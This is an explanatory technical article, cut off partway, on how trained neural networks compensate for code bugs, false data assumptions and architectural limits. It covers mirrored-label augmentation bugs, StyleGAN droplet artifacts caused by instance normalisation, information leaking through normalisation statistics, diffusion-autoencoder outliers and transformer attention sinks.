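# How to tell from its internal representations whether a neural network is working around a bug or a wrong assumption

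## How a network can learn around a mistake

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers fit a set of examples. If the code that prepares the examples contains an error, or the design rests on a wrong assumption about the data, the mistake is hard to notice because the program usually runs without an error message and training adjusts the numbers with the mistake in place. The network may then give good answers by compensating for the mistake. This compensation takes up part of the network and leaves traces in the internal numbers that someone who knows what to look for can sometimes find.

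*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a 2019 blog post of practical debugging advice by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a well-known example. People who train image networks often enlarge their data by adding left-right mirror images of the pictures they already have, a practice called data augmentation. A label such as "cat" stays correct when the picture is mirrored, but in a label such as "the car faces left", the code has to swap left and right. Karpathy imagines a programmer who forgets the swap, so every mirrored picture with such a label has the wrong answer. The network can still work "pretty well", he writes, because it can learn to detect mirrored pictures and then mirror its own predictions.

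Karpathy gave this as a warning and reported no experiment. Whether it is plausible depends on how complex a mechanism the trick needs and whether a mirrored photograph looks different from an ordinary one.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's output is called its activation. A linear unit skips this function and outputs the sum itself. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer has many channels. Each channel applies one small filter at every position of the image, so its activations form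 a grid called a feature map.

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space called the layer's latent space. (The term also covers the compressed code in an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it.) A property of the input may correspond to a direction or a region in this space. Looking for a workaround largely means looking there for a property that the task gives no reason to store.

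A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight and bias changed slightly (these rates of change are the gradient), moves each of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. It treats a label that a bug has made wrong the same way as a correct one, so if some combination of weights fits the wrong labels too, training may well find it.

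Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a fixed mean and spread, or to a fixed size, to keep them in a manageable range during training. Every network has limited capacity, meaning the units, parameters (weights and biases), dimensions and numerical precision it can devote to its task.

### The mirrored arrow

A toy version of Karpathy's example can be solved by hand. Each picture shows an arrow, and the code mirrors a random half of the pictures. Let s = +1 if the arrow points right in the picture the network receives, and s = −1 if it points left. Let c = +1 if the picture is unchanged, and c = −1 if it was mirrored. Suppose that something in the picture, perhaps a line of text, shows whether it was mirrored.

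If the code swaps the label along with the picture, the label y always matches what the picture shows, so y = s. One linear unit solves this with weight 1 on s, no bias, and weight 0 on the cue c, which isn't needed.

If the programmer forgets the swap, the label still gives the direction that the arrow had before mirroring. That direction is s for an original picture and −s for a mirrored one, so y = s·c. There are four cases:

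| s | c | label y = s·c | ReLU(s + c) | ReLU(−s − c) | sum of the two, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

No linear unit can produce these labels. Its output would be w₁s + w₂c + b, which must be positive in the top two rows. Adding those two outputs cancels the weights and leaves 2b, so b must be positive. The bottom two rows require negative outputs, and adding those also leaves 2b, so b must also be negative. This contradiction is why "exclusive or" (XOR) is the usual classroom example of a task that needs a hidden layer. A single linear unit can get at most three of the four rows right.

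Two hidden ReLU units are enough, as the right-hand columns show:

y = ReLU(s + c) + ReLU(−s − c) − 1.

This network has nine weights and biases, while the single linear unit has three. The workaround therefore takes only six more parameters, at least when s and c are already available as clean numbers. In a real network they are not, and earlier layers have to compute c from the pixels, which presumably takes far more than two units.

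The bug can also lower accuracy. Suppose the cue is readable in only 80% of the pictures. In the other 20%, c = 0 and the formula gives exactly 0, which favors neither answer. No rule could do better than guessing on these, because the code mirrored half of them and nothing in them shows which half. A guess is right half the time, so the accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 90%. With the correct labels it would have been 100%, since the arrow itself is always visible. The bug has used up hidden units and lowered accuracy by ten points without producing an error message. A programmer who never saw the corrected version could easily blame the missing ten points on the natural difficulty of the task.

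The final test may not expose the bug either. Programmers normally mirror pictures only during training, so every test picture is an original, and c = +1 wherever the cue is readable. The formula then reduces to y = s, the correct rule, so on those pictures the buggy network gives the same answers as a sound one. The two differ internally, because the buggy network computes c. Someone could look for c with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. The evidence is clearer in the layers before the network combines the cue with the arrow. After that step, the cue is recoverable in only half of the cases, because the bottom two rows of the table have opposite values of c but the same pair of hidden activations, (0, 0).

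### Whether mirroring is visible in real photographs

The 80% figure was made up. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how well a network can tell real photographs from their mirror images. (A thing is chiral if it differs from its mirror image, as a hand does.) They took 700,000 photos of people from Instagram, set 5,000 aside for testing, mirrored each photo, and trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, to classify images as original or mirrored. Guessing would score 50%. They started with a network already trained to recognise objects, because networks trained from scratch always picked up faint signals unrelated to what the photos showed.

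When the researchers shrank the photos to a standard size, the network reached 92%. Heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to its answers often pointed at the corners, probably because of the JPEG format. JPEG cuts an image into square blocks starting from the top left, so any incomplete blocks end up at the right and bottom edges, and mirroring moves the ones on the right to the left. When the researchers cropped the photos at random instead, accuracy fell to 80%, and much of the remaining accuracy came from writing on clothes and in the background. On photos without text it was 74%. The remaining cues included shirt collars, which tend to button on one side, wristwatches, which most people wear on the left, and phones held up to a mirror. Faces alone gave 81%, possibly because of how people part their hair and where they look. In a sample checked by hand, about twice as many people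 parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and gaze-tracking software classified more than two thirds of the portraits as looking towards the left.

Some of these networks scored lower on other datasets. The face network scored 60% on a different collection of faces, and the Instagram networks scored between 55% and 59% on a general selection of Flickr photos, which included landscapes and close-ups with no people.

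In another experiment, Lin and colleagues generated images of random noise, which have no content and are statistically the same as their mirror images. They then applied two steps that ordinary cameras perform, demosaicing, which fills in the colours that each sensor pixel did not record, and JPEG compression. According to their theory, processing cannot make a symmetric collection of images asymmetric if mirroring an image before processing gives the same result as mirroring it afterwards. This condition can be written as J(T(x)) = T(J(x)) for every image x, where T is mirroring and J is the processing. Demosaicing meets it when the image is an odd number of pixels wide, and JPEG compression meets it when the width is a multiple of 16. No width is both, so the two steps together always fail the condition.

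The researchers trained networks on noise images 99, 100 and 112 pixels wide. Where the theory predicted a trace, the networks distinguished mirrored from unmirrored noise almost perfectly, and where it predicted none, their accuracy never exceeded 50%. Random cropping erased the trace when only one of the two processing steps was applied, but when both were applied, a network scored 100% despite the cropping. A camera can therefore leave a trace that reveals mirroring even when nothing in the scene does. However, the experiment used synthetic noise and simulated processing, and the 80% accuracy on cropped Instagram photos suggests that the trace is much harder to use in real pictures.

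In the arrow example, a network that always sees the arrow but misjudges the mirroring gets the label wrong, so its accuracy on the buggy labels equals its accuracy at detecting mirrored pictures. If a fraction r of the pictures has a readable cue, that accuracy is (1 + r)/2. The 80% on cropped photos therefore corresponds to a readable cue in 60% of them, and the best Flickr result, 59%, to a readable cue in 18%. The Flickr figure probably understates what is possible, because the network had trained only on Instagram. So Karpathy's "pretty well" is believable for photos of people in a city street but doubtful for photos of forests. The study did not train a network with his labelling bug. It shows that the cue exists, and the arithmetic above shows that a network that can detect the cue needs little extra computation to use it. Neither shows how often a network learns to do both in training.

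### What counts as a workaround

A workaround is learned computation that would be unnecessary if someone removed a specific bug, constraint or false assumption. Because this definition is counterfactual, anyone who claims to have found a workaround must name the flaw and say what would change if it were fixed. In the arrow example, the fix is one line of code, and a network retrained after it would not need to compute c. Matched retraining means training the network again with only the suspected flaw corrected, then comparing the two networks.

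Many bugs lead to no workaround at all. A bug is called silent if it causes no crash or other obvious symptom. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent bugs are hard to catch automatically because the correct result depends on the context, so no universal check exists. But a silent bug does not necessarily make the network compensate. In one of Karpathy's examples, a programmer means to cap the gradients, a common way to keep training stable, but caps the loss instead. Training then ignores the most unusual examples, and the network cannot recover them. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, examined 28 reproduced bugs in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. Thirteen stopped the program with an error, six turned out to be questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. One of the nine shuffled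 the inputs and the labels independently of each other, which left nothing to learn. Another applied the same mathematical function twice, which only slowed training.

Old stories about networks that run in spite of their bugs often leave it unclear whether the network learned to compensate. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) collects several. Around 2019, a group that included Gwern Branwen and Shawn Presser trained image generators with code that contained an arithmetic error. The generators worked, but never as well as the published original, and the group found the error only after it had disbanded. The networks may have learned to compensate in part, or their undamaged parts may have kept working at a lower quality. A better example of compensation is Madaline I, an adaptive machine that the engineer Bernard Widrow built around 1962 in a rush for a technical meeting. It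 sorted complex patterns in front of the audience. His team later discovered that about a quarter of its circuitry was defective, with backward connections, short circuits and bad solder joints. Widrow concluded that the machine could adapt around its flaws, though with reduced capacity.

Workarounds are also easy to confuse with shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue in the data that happens to predict the label and lets the network avoid the harder computation its designer intended. Lin and colleagues recall an earlier project in which networks were meant to learn about objects by working out the relative position of patches cut from one photo. Although the code had no bug, the networks sometimes used chromatic aberration, the colour fringes that a lens produces and that vary across the picture. Unlike a shortcut, a workaround adds computation that the task never needed. The two can occur together.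 If a network copes with unswapped labels by reading JPEG traces in the corners, its workaround relies on a shortcut, and the network will probably perform worse on cropped pictures.

### Where workarounds come from

Some workarounds begin with an error in the code, as with Karpathy's mirrored labels. Networks usually process examples in batches, and Karpathy has also come across code, a few times, that rearranges an array incorrectly and leaks information from one example in a batch into another. He writes that the network will typically still train well enough because it learns to ignore the data from the other examples.

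Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the mirroring mistake in *SIGMA*, where they trained a network to mark which parts of a picture someone had edited, given the picture before and after and the written editing instruction. Their code mirrored both pictures at random but left the instruction unchanged, so "the chair on the left" could end up describing a chair on the right. Wording of this kind occurred in 5.7% of the samples, and the code mirrored half of those, so about 2.9% of the training data was contradictory. The team then retrained the network without mirroring those samples and changed nothing else. Agreement with human annotators, on a scale up to 100, rose from 77.35 to 78.66 on one collection and from 72.05 to 72.62 on another. This is good evidence that the mistake did harm. It doesn't show whether the first network had learned to detect mirrored pictures, which would have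 helped it only slightly in training because so few samples were contradictory.

Other workarounds begin with a false assumption about the data. The code then does what its author intended, so rereading it will not help. For example, anyone who adds mirrored pictures, even with correctly handled labels, assumes that a picture and its reflection are equally likely. Lin and colleagues write this as D(x) = D(T(x)), where D is the distribution of pictures and T is the mirroring. *Counting Fish with Temporal Representations of Sonar Video* (2025) describes a case where this assumption fails. In the spawning season many more fish swim upstream than downstream, and a plain left-right flip hides that imbalance from the network. The flip made the counts worse whichever set of labels the researchers trained on, while a version adapted to sonar images made them better. These results show that the false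 assumption did harm, but not whether the network also used capacity to compensate for it.

The remaining source is the architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections, which may prevent the network from doing something the task requires. This can happen even when the code has no bugs and the assumptions about the data are correct. For example, suppose a layer outputs the pair (3, 4) for one input and (30, 40) for another, and a normalisation step then rescales every pair to length 1. Both become (0.6, 0.8), which removes the factor of ten between them. If a later layer needs that factor to give the right answer, training can lower the loss only by finding another way to represent it that survives the rescaling.

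## Spikes in image networks that get information past normalisation

StyleGAN, NVIDIA's 2018 image generator, produced convincing photographs of people who do not exist, but many contained a small round blemish that looked like a drop of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blemish to the generator's normalisation layers and proposed that the generator had learned to make it because it carries information those layers would otherwise erase. If they are right, the blemish is a workaround for a constraint in the architecture.

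StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator starts with a 4×4 grid and doubles the resolution until it reaches 1024×1024. A list of random numbers, the latent code, determines which picture comes out. The network uses this code to calculate a "style" for each layer, a set of numbers that control how strongly each feature map contributes.

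### What instance normalisation erases

StyleGAN normalises each feature map of each image separately, which is called instance normalisation. For a map with height H and width W, the layer calculates the mean μ and the variance σ² of the HW activations x:

μ = (1/HW) Σ x

σ² = (1/HW) Σ (x − μ)²

It then replaces every activation with

y = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Whatever the map contained before, it now has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (or spread) of 1.

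Suppose an earlier layer multiplies a whole map by a positive number a. The mean becomes aμ and the spread becomes aσ, so, ignoring ε, the output is (ax − aμ)/(aσ) = (x − μ)/σ, the same as without the multiplication. A map of faint freckles and a map of heavy freckles in the same places therefore become identical after normalisation, and no later layer can recover the difference from them.

After normalising each feature map, StyleGAN multiplies it by one number from the style and adds another. The map's new strength therefore comes from the style, not from what the preceding layers calculated. The designers accepted this because a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, and one of StyleGAN's attractions is that users can combine the coarse-layer style from one latent code with the fine-layer style from another. Without some correction for the amplification, the later layers would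 receive activations on a scale they could not handle.

### How a spike can preserve strength

The mean and the spread depend on every position in the map, so one extreme activation can change how the layer rescales all the others. Take a 64×64 map, which has 4,096 positions, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If one position takes the value h, the variance becomes approximately 1 + h²/4096. With h = 640 that is 1 + 100, so the spread is about 10, and normalisation shrinks the rest of the map to about a tenth of its former size. Other heights give other scales:

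| Height of the spike | Spread of the map | Factor applied to the rest | Spike after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| 64 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 45 |
| 128 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 57 |
| 320 | 5.1 | 0.20 | 63 |
| 640 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 64 |

Between the last two rows, the normalised spike hardly changes, while the values in the rest of the map halve. The information is in the scale of those values, so someone who examined only the spike would find little of it.

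Karras and colleagues hypothesise that the generator creates a strong, localised spike that dominates the normalisation statistics, which lets it scale the signal elsewhere freely. They describe the generator as "sneaking signal strength information past instance normalization". The phrase is figurative, since training would have to produce this behaviour by lowering the loss.

Spikes of the same height in every map can also carry information about strength past normalisation. Suppose one 64×64 map has a spread of 1 and another has a spread of 10, and both contain a spike of 6,400. The spikes raise both spreads to about 100. After normalisation, the rest of the first map has a spread of 0.01 and the rest of the second has a spread of 0.1, so the second is still ten times as strong. Without the spikes, both would have had a spread of 1. Similar spikes preserve the maps' relative strengths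 because they make the layer divide every map by about the same amount.

A single pixel has less influence in a larger map. A 1024×1024 map has 256 times as many positions as a 64×64 map, so to have the same effect a spike must be 16 times as high or cover a patch of 16×16 positions. This may be part of why the spike ends up as a blob large enough to see.

### Droplets, and what happens without them

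Karras and colleagues found the droplet in all the generator's feature maps from the 64×64 layers upward, growing stronger at each higher resolution. It was there even when the finished picture looked clean. Its consistency puzzled them, because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a regular blemish, and training should then have removed it. Its survival suggests that it was a net benefit to the generator.

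The droplet was missing from perhaps 0.1% of images, by the researchers' estimate, and those images were badly corrupted. The supplement to *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* compares a good image with a broken one layer by layer. At 64×64 the two looked similar. At 128×128 the good image had a clear droplet, while the broken one had none and its normalised maps showed stronger facial features. At 256×256 the broken image's activations overshot, and several spurious droplets formed at higher resolutions. The researchers concluded that the generator "fully relies" on the droplet.

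The arithmetic above predicts this kind of failure. If the later layers have adapted to maps that a spike has reduced to a tenth of their strength, they receive everything at ten times the usual strength when the spike does not form. If the spike were a blemish with no function, the picture would have been better without it.

Still, the researchers observed these failures rather than causing them, so something else may have gone wrong between 64×64 and 128×128 that both prevented the droplet and ruined the face. Even if the later layers do depend on the spike, it could have begun as an accident that they came to depend on because they trained with it present. A more direct test would be to change the spike's height by hand in a working image and check whether the rest of the picture becomes stronger or weaker by the predicted amount.

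### Replacing normalisation with demodulation

Karras and colleagues note that removing the normalisation altogether gets rid of the droplets and slightly improves image quality, but it also takes away control over styles at different scales. They therefore looked for a correction that would undo the style's amplification without measuring the feature maps.

Their solution, weight demodulation, works on the weights of the convolution. Let w_ijk be the weight that connects input map i to output map j at position k of the filter, and let s_i be the style's scale for input map i. Multiplying an input map by s_i has the same effect as multiplying its weights:

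w′_ijk = s_i · w_ijk

If the input activations are independent of one another and each has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of output map j is

σ_j = √(Σ_i,k w′_ijk²).

Dividing by this number brings the output back to an expected standard deviation of 1, and the division can again act on the weights:

w″_ijk = w′_ijk / √(Σ_i,k w′_ijk² + ε)

For example, suppose an output map has just two weights, 0.6 and 0.8, and the style multiplies the first input by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. The modulated weights are 3 and 0.8. The root of their summed squares is 3.1, and dividing by it gives demodulated weights of 0.97 and 0.26. The style has made the first input dominate, but the output has not grown overall.

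Unlike instance normalisation, this method does not use the activations to calculate the divisor. If both inputs are ten times stronger than usual, the output is ten times stronger too. A spike leaves the divisor unchanged, so it can no longer control the scale of the other activations. Karras and colleagues call the method weaker than instance normalisation because it relies on an assumption about the activations rather than their actual values.

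The droplets disappeared from both the images and the activations. The researchers trained the old and new generators on two collections of photographs, 70,000 of faces and 893,000 of cars, and compared them on four measures. FID (Fréchet inception distance) uses an image-classifying network to measure how much the generated images as a group differ from the real ones. Path length measures how much the image changes when the latent code changes slightly, so a lower value means a smoother generator. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training data, and recall is the share of the training data that the generator can produce.

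| | Faces, old | Faces, new | Cars, old | Cars, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 4.40 | 4.39 | 3.27 | 3.04 |
| Path length (lower is better) | 212.1 | 175.4 | 1484.5 | 862.4 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.685 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.399 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.488 |

Path length fell by 17% for faces and by 42% for cars, but FID barely changed on faces, so anyone who watched only FID would have concluded that the droplets did no harm. Precision dropped slightly and recall rose, which Karras and colleagues consider a good exchange because a user can trade recall for precision but not the reverse.

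This comes close to matched retraining, but the new generator also differed in smaller ways. For example, the researchers had moved the biases and random noise inputs to a different place in each layer and simplified how the noise was scaled. They report that the changes made before demodulation had a neutral or slightly positive effect on the quality scores. They averaged each score over ten calculations, but all ten used the same selected snapshot of a training run, so the averages do not show how much a second run would have differed. In the same paper, they measured how much of its output resolution the generator actually used, a more direct way to look for wasted capacity.

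### Could the droplet be an accident?

Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, explain the same droplets without assuming they serve a purpose. They argue that training concentrates on the face and has less influence on the background. A layer has up to 512 feature maps, so at least one is likely to have a small background patch with a very high activation. Later layers then copy and amplify the patch.

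They argue for the amplification with a short calculation. Suppose a fraction α of the positions in a map has activations far above the rest. After instance normalisation, the average activation at those positions is about √((1 − α)/α). This is 1.7 for a feature that covers a quarter of the map and 16 for a patch of 4 pixels in a 32×32 map. The artifacts that Tan and colleagues saw at that resolution covered 3 or 4 pixels.

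Normalisation amplifies the patch only relative to features in other maps. It subtracts one number from the whole map and divides the whole map by another, so it can't make the patch larger relative to other features in the same map. When the next convolution adds the maps together, a patch at 16 overwhelms an eye or a mouth at 1.7, and the patch spreads into maps that did not have it. For a single pixel in a 64×64 map, the formula gives 64, the same limit as in the spike example. The two explanations use the same arithmetic but differ on whether the spike does anything useful.

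Tan and colleagues also switched off individual units (here, whole feature maps) to see what happened to the droplet. They first trained a StyleGAN without its random noise inputs, so that nothing else would vary between pictures. At 8×8, switching off just the unit with the highest activation at the droplet's location moved the droplet elsewhere. Switching off the strongest unit at the new location moved it again, but further ablations had little effect on its position. The same 8×8 unit was responsible in many images, and the network had learned unusually large constants for rescaling and shifting it.

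At 128×128, by contrast, switching off units one at a time changed the droplet's colour or texture but did not move it. It stayed in place even when the researchers switched off every unit but one. So the early layers determine where the droplet goes, and by 128×128 practically every map contains information about its location. One would expect a droplet to move when its source disappears if the generator needs a spike somewhere and the location does not matter. One would expect the same if the second-strongest accidental patch takes over when the strongest is gone.

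Their claim about what causes the droplets is weaker. When they kept the latent code fixed and changed only the noise inputs, the droplet moved while the face stayed nearly the same. They concluded that the noise triggers the droplet and the learned generator does not. But the StyleGANs they trained without noise also had droplets. Noise evidently influences where the droplet goes in an ordinary StyleGAN, but droplets can form without it.

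To find out which part of StyleGAN was responsible, they undid its differences from its predecessor one at a time and retrained. Droplets still appeared after they removed the noise, the styles, the blurring, or the small network that processes the latent code, and after they changed the input of the first layer. Droplets also appeared when they trained on a different collection of faces. They disappeared only when the researchers replaced instance normalisation with the older pixel normalisation, which made the images worse overall. Pixel normalisation takes the C activations at one position, one from each map, and divides them by their root mean square:

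y_c = x_c / √((1/C) Σ_i x_i² + ε)

This is good evidence that instance normalisation is necessary for the droplets, but it fits both explanations. Under pixel normalisation a spike affects only its own position, so the network cannot use it to control the scale at other positions, and an accidental patch cannot overwhelm the other maps. Pixel normalisation also preserves the ratio between the maps at each position, so the network has no lost information to get past the normalisation. Weight demodulation leaves the same ambiguity. An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping instance normalisation and giving the later layers the erased means and spreads by another route. The droplet should then become unnecessary and fade during training if it is a workaround, but remain if it is an accident that normalisation makes worse.

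Tan and colleagues came closest to this with a layer that mixes the two kinds of normalisation. For each feature map, the network learns a number ρ between 0 (pure instance normalisation) and 1 (pure pixel normalisation). Every ρ started at 0. After training, the early layers still relied mainly on instance normalisation, while the later ones had largely moved to pixel normalisation. The sample images had no droplets and looked better than those made with pixel normalisation alone. The shift in the later layers suggests that instance normalisation was a real constraint there, which somewhat favours the workaround explanation. The ruined face in the earlier images without a droplet also favours it, because if the droplet were an accident, its absence would be expected to ruin the face only if later layers had come to depend on it.

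### Sending messages through the statistics

The workaround explanation assumes that a network can learn to use normalisation statistics. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spooky Action at a Distance* by training a small network on a task that would be impossible without those statistics.

The network received a sequence of 600 random numbers and had to output each number's position in the sequence, on a scale from −0.5 at the start to 0.5 at the end. It was a convolutional network with 32 layers and filters 5 positions wide, so each output could depend on inputs up to 64 positions away in either direction, a range called the receptive field. The only clue to position was the zeros that the code added beyond each end of the sequence. In the middle of the sequence, the receptive field contained only random numbers, which had the same statistics everywhere. Pfrommer and colleagues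 proved that, without normalisation, all middle positions must therefore have the same average output.

Training confirmed this. The network without normalisation located positions near the ends, but its answers averaged about zero in between. A nearly identical network with instance normalisation gave answers whose average rose steadily along the entire sequence, though individual answers varied because the inputs were random. The researchers also trained probes on each layer to predict position, and found that location information moved inward from the ends faster than the receptive field alone would allow.

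An unusual activation anywhere changes the mean and spread, and so changes the activations everywhere. Under the proposed mechanism, this change can carry specific information between two positions with overlapping receptive fields, because they share some of the same random inputs. If the activation at one position changes the statistics in a way that depends on those shared inputs, the change is informative at the other position but looks like noise at distant ones.

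To check this, Pfrommer and colleagues took two sequences of 129 random numbers and copied the end of the first to the start of the second. One network processed the sequences separately except in its normalisation layers, which pooled both. The network had to output −1 for the first sequence and +1 for the second. With no shared numbers this is impossible, and the best answer is 0 for both, which gives an error of 1. As they lengthened the shared part, the error stayed near 1 at first, then fell to almost zero when the shared part reached about half of the sequence.

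A single exchange of this kind could carry location information at most 192 positions from an end, three times the reach of the receptive field. The middle of the sequence is 300 positions from either end, so the network must have passed the information in several steps at different layers.

The effect also occurred with group normalisation, which divides the feature maps into groups and calculates one mean and one spread for each. Location information travelled further when there were more groups, as expected if each group's statistics act as a separate channel. Batch normalisation, which pools several examples, produced the effect too, in an experiment with 4 examples at a time and sequences of 250 numbers. After training, programs normally replace the current batch's statistics with stored averages, and the effect disappeared when the researchers made that switch. A sharp drop in performance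 at this point may therefore mean that a network was passing information through the batch statistics, although the usual explanation is that the stored averages differ from the batch values.

The network in this experiment uses normalisation to get around its limited receptive field, whereas StyleGAN, under the proposed explanation, gets around normalisation itself. Both workarounds rely on one position being able to change the scale of all the others, and Pfrommer and colleagues show that a network can learn to use this during training. However, they measured what the network could locate, not whether the activations that carried the messages formed spikes.

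Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the result matters for existing systems such as an influential 2022 method for planning robot movements. Its designers relied on a limited receptive field to let the program combine pieces of different demonstrations, but the network contains group normalisation, so distant parts of a plan may influence one another.

### Diffusion models and autoencoders

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. They learn to remove noise from images, and create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. In several of them, the diffusion model works on the latent code of an autoencoder, whose decoder turns the finished code into pixels. Both the diffusion model and the decoder commonly use group normalisation, which erases the overall strength of each group of feature maps but keeps the ratios within it.

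Karras, Aittala and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the droplets, studied a widely used type of diffusion network in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023). They found that activations kept growing throughout training, although each block already contained group normalisation. When they also added group normalisation to the main path through the network, the images became much worse. They suggest that this "may be related" to the behaviour of StyleGAN, whose layers had learned to bypass normalisation by creating artifacts, but they do not describe spikes in the diffusion network.

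They then used the weights to control the size of the activations, much as demodulation does, and removed the group normalisation layers. FID improved from 3.02 to 2.71. The same step added a quarter as many pixel normalisation layers and made several other changes, so the improvement can't be credited to removing group normalisation alone.

The evidence for something like droplets is better in autoencoders. In *LiteVAE*, Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2024) noticed that some areas in their decoder's feature maps had much stronger activations than others. They blamed group normalisation, for the reason given in the StyleGAN work, and replaced it with a version of demodulation in which the network learns the scales s_i directly instead of receiving them from a style. The maps became more even in the examples they show. Reconstruction quality improved only slightly, with FID falling from 1.01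 to 0.97. The new decoder also lost less quality on images of a different size from the ones it had trained on. A decoder that relied on spikes should be sensitive to image size, because a spike's influence depends on how many positions the map has. But Sadat and colleagues attribute the improvement to more balanced maps in general, and they did not test whether the strong areas controlled the scale of the rest.

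Berrada Ifriqi, Astolfi and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives*, wanted to train a diffusion model by comparing what its latent code and the correct one produce inside the decoder. In the decoder's deeper layers, they found small patches whose activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest of the map and could dominate the comparison. The patches appeared consistently in the openly available autoencoders they tested, including those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its successor SDXL. Outliers of this size also occur in transformers, the type of network behind language models, where researchers call them massive activations.

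Their remedy was a simple detector that works on each map separately:

1. Find the values that mark off the lowest 2% and the highest 2% of the activations.
2. Move both limits outward by a safety margin, so that a map without outliers loses nothing.
3. Mark every position whose activation lies beyond the limits.
4. Clean up the result by discarding small isolated marks and keeping compact patches.

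The training procedure then ignores the marked positions. Someone looking for spikes in another network could use the same steps, but the clean-up can discard a spike that is only one pixel wide, so it helps to inspect the marks before that step too. Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues call the method a temporary patch and say the long-term solution is to train better autoencoders. They ignored the outliers only in the comparison and left them in the decoder, so their results don't show whether the decoder needs them.

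### The dispute over Stable Diffusion's latent code

The patches in those decoders arise after the latent code has been made, but a dispute in 2024 concerned the code itself. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder represents each block of 8×8 pixels by four numbers at one position in the latent code, and one would expect these numbers to describe mainly that block and its surroundings. Critics claimed that the autoencoder passes information about the whole picture through one small spot in the code. If so, the diffusion model would have to get that spot exactly right, since a mistake there would damage the entire picture.

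The direct test, which Ethan Smith used in disputing the claim, is to overwrite the spot and decode the image again. If the distant parts of the picture stay the same, the decoder did not need the spot to draw them. If they change, the result is harder to interpret. The overwrite may have removed global information held in the spot. But the new values may also have produced a very large activation in the decoder, which would change the group normalisation statistics and rescale the whole picture even if the spot never held any global information.

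Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues later ran a related experiment on the Stable Diffusion autoencoder. They added a small amount of random noise to selected positions in the latent code before decoding it. Noise at some positions caused only local damage, but they report many cases where the same amount at other positions degraded the whole image. They conclude that certain regions of the code can contain high-level information. The results support the critics' claim that a small error in the wrong place can spoil the whole picture, but don't establish whether the sensitive positions store global information, since the decoder's normalisation could spread the damage in the way just described.

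Swapping the spots of a bright image and a dark one would help to decide whether the spot stores overall brightness. If it does, the bright image should become darker throughout and the dark one lighter. If the spot stores nothing global and the damage comes from disturbed normalisation, the change should depend on how large the new activations are and have no consistent relation to the brightness of the image they came from.

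## Attention heads that cannot abstain

The attention heads in a language model's transformer must produce an output even when there is nothing useful to add. Trained transformers show a pattern that seems to get around this requirement, often accompanied by activations as extreme as those in StyleGAN's droplets. Researchers have also trained transformers without the requirement, so there is better evidence about whether the pattern is a workaround than there is for image generators.

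A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. In a large model, the list has several thousand entries, called channels. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, partly through attention heads, which move information between tokens. For example, a head might copy information about a noun to a pronoun that refers to it. When there is no pronoun, this head should add zero, but the standard attention formula makes that difficult.

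### Softmax attention

For the token at position i, with vector x_i, a head uses three learned matrices to calculate a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and values determine what the information is. The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j, which gives a score, or logit:

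s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the query. The softmax function turns the logits into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

In most language models, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the sums run from position 1 to position i.

Softmax divides each logit's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so a head's attention weights always sum to 1. The head can't abstain by making every logit low, because only the differences between logits affect the weights. With 1,024 keys, each key gets a weight of 1/1,024 whether all the logits are 0 or all are −100. The output is then the average of the values, which is generally not zero, and the layer adds it to the token's vector whether it is useful or not.

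### How a head can learn to add almost nothing

Trained heads commonly solve this problem with an attention sink, a token that receives much of the weight although its content is of little use. The solution has three parts:

1. One token serves as the sink. In language models it is usually the first token, because every later token can draw on it.
2. The value matrix turns the sink's vector into a value close to zero, so the weight on it contributes almost nothing.
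3. The sink's key produces a high logit with most queries, so the sink takes nearly all the weight unless another token's logit is higher still.

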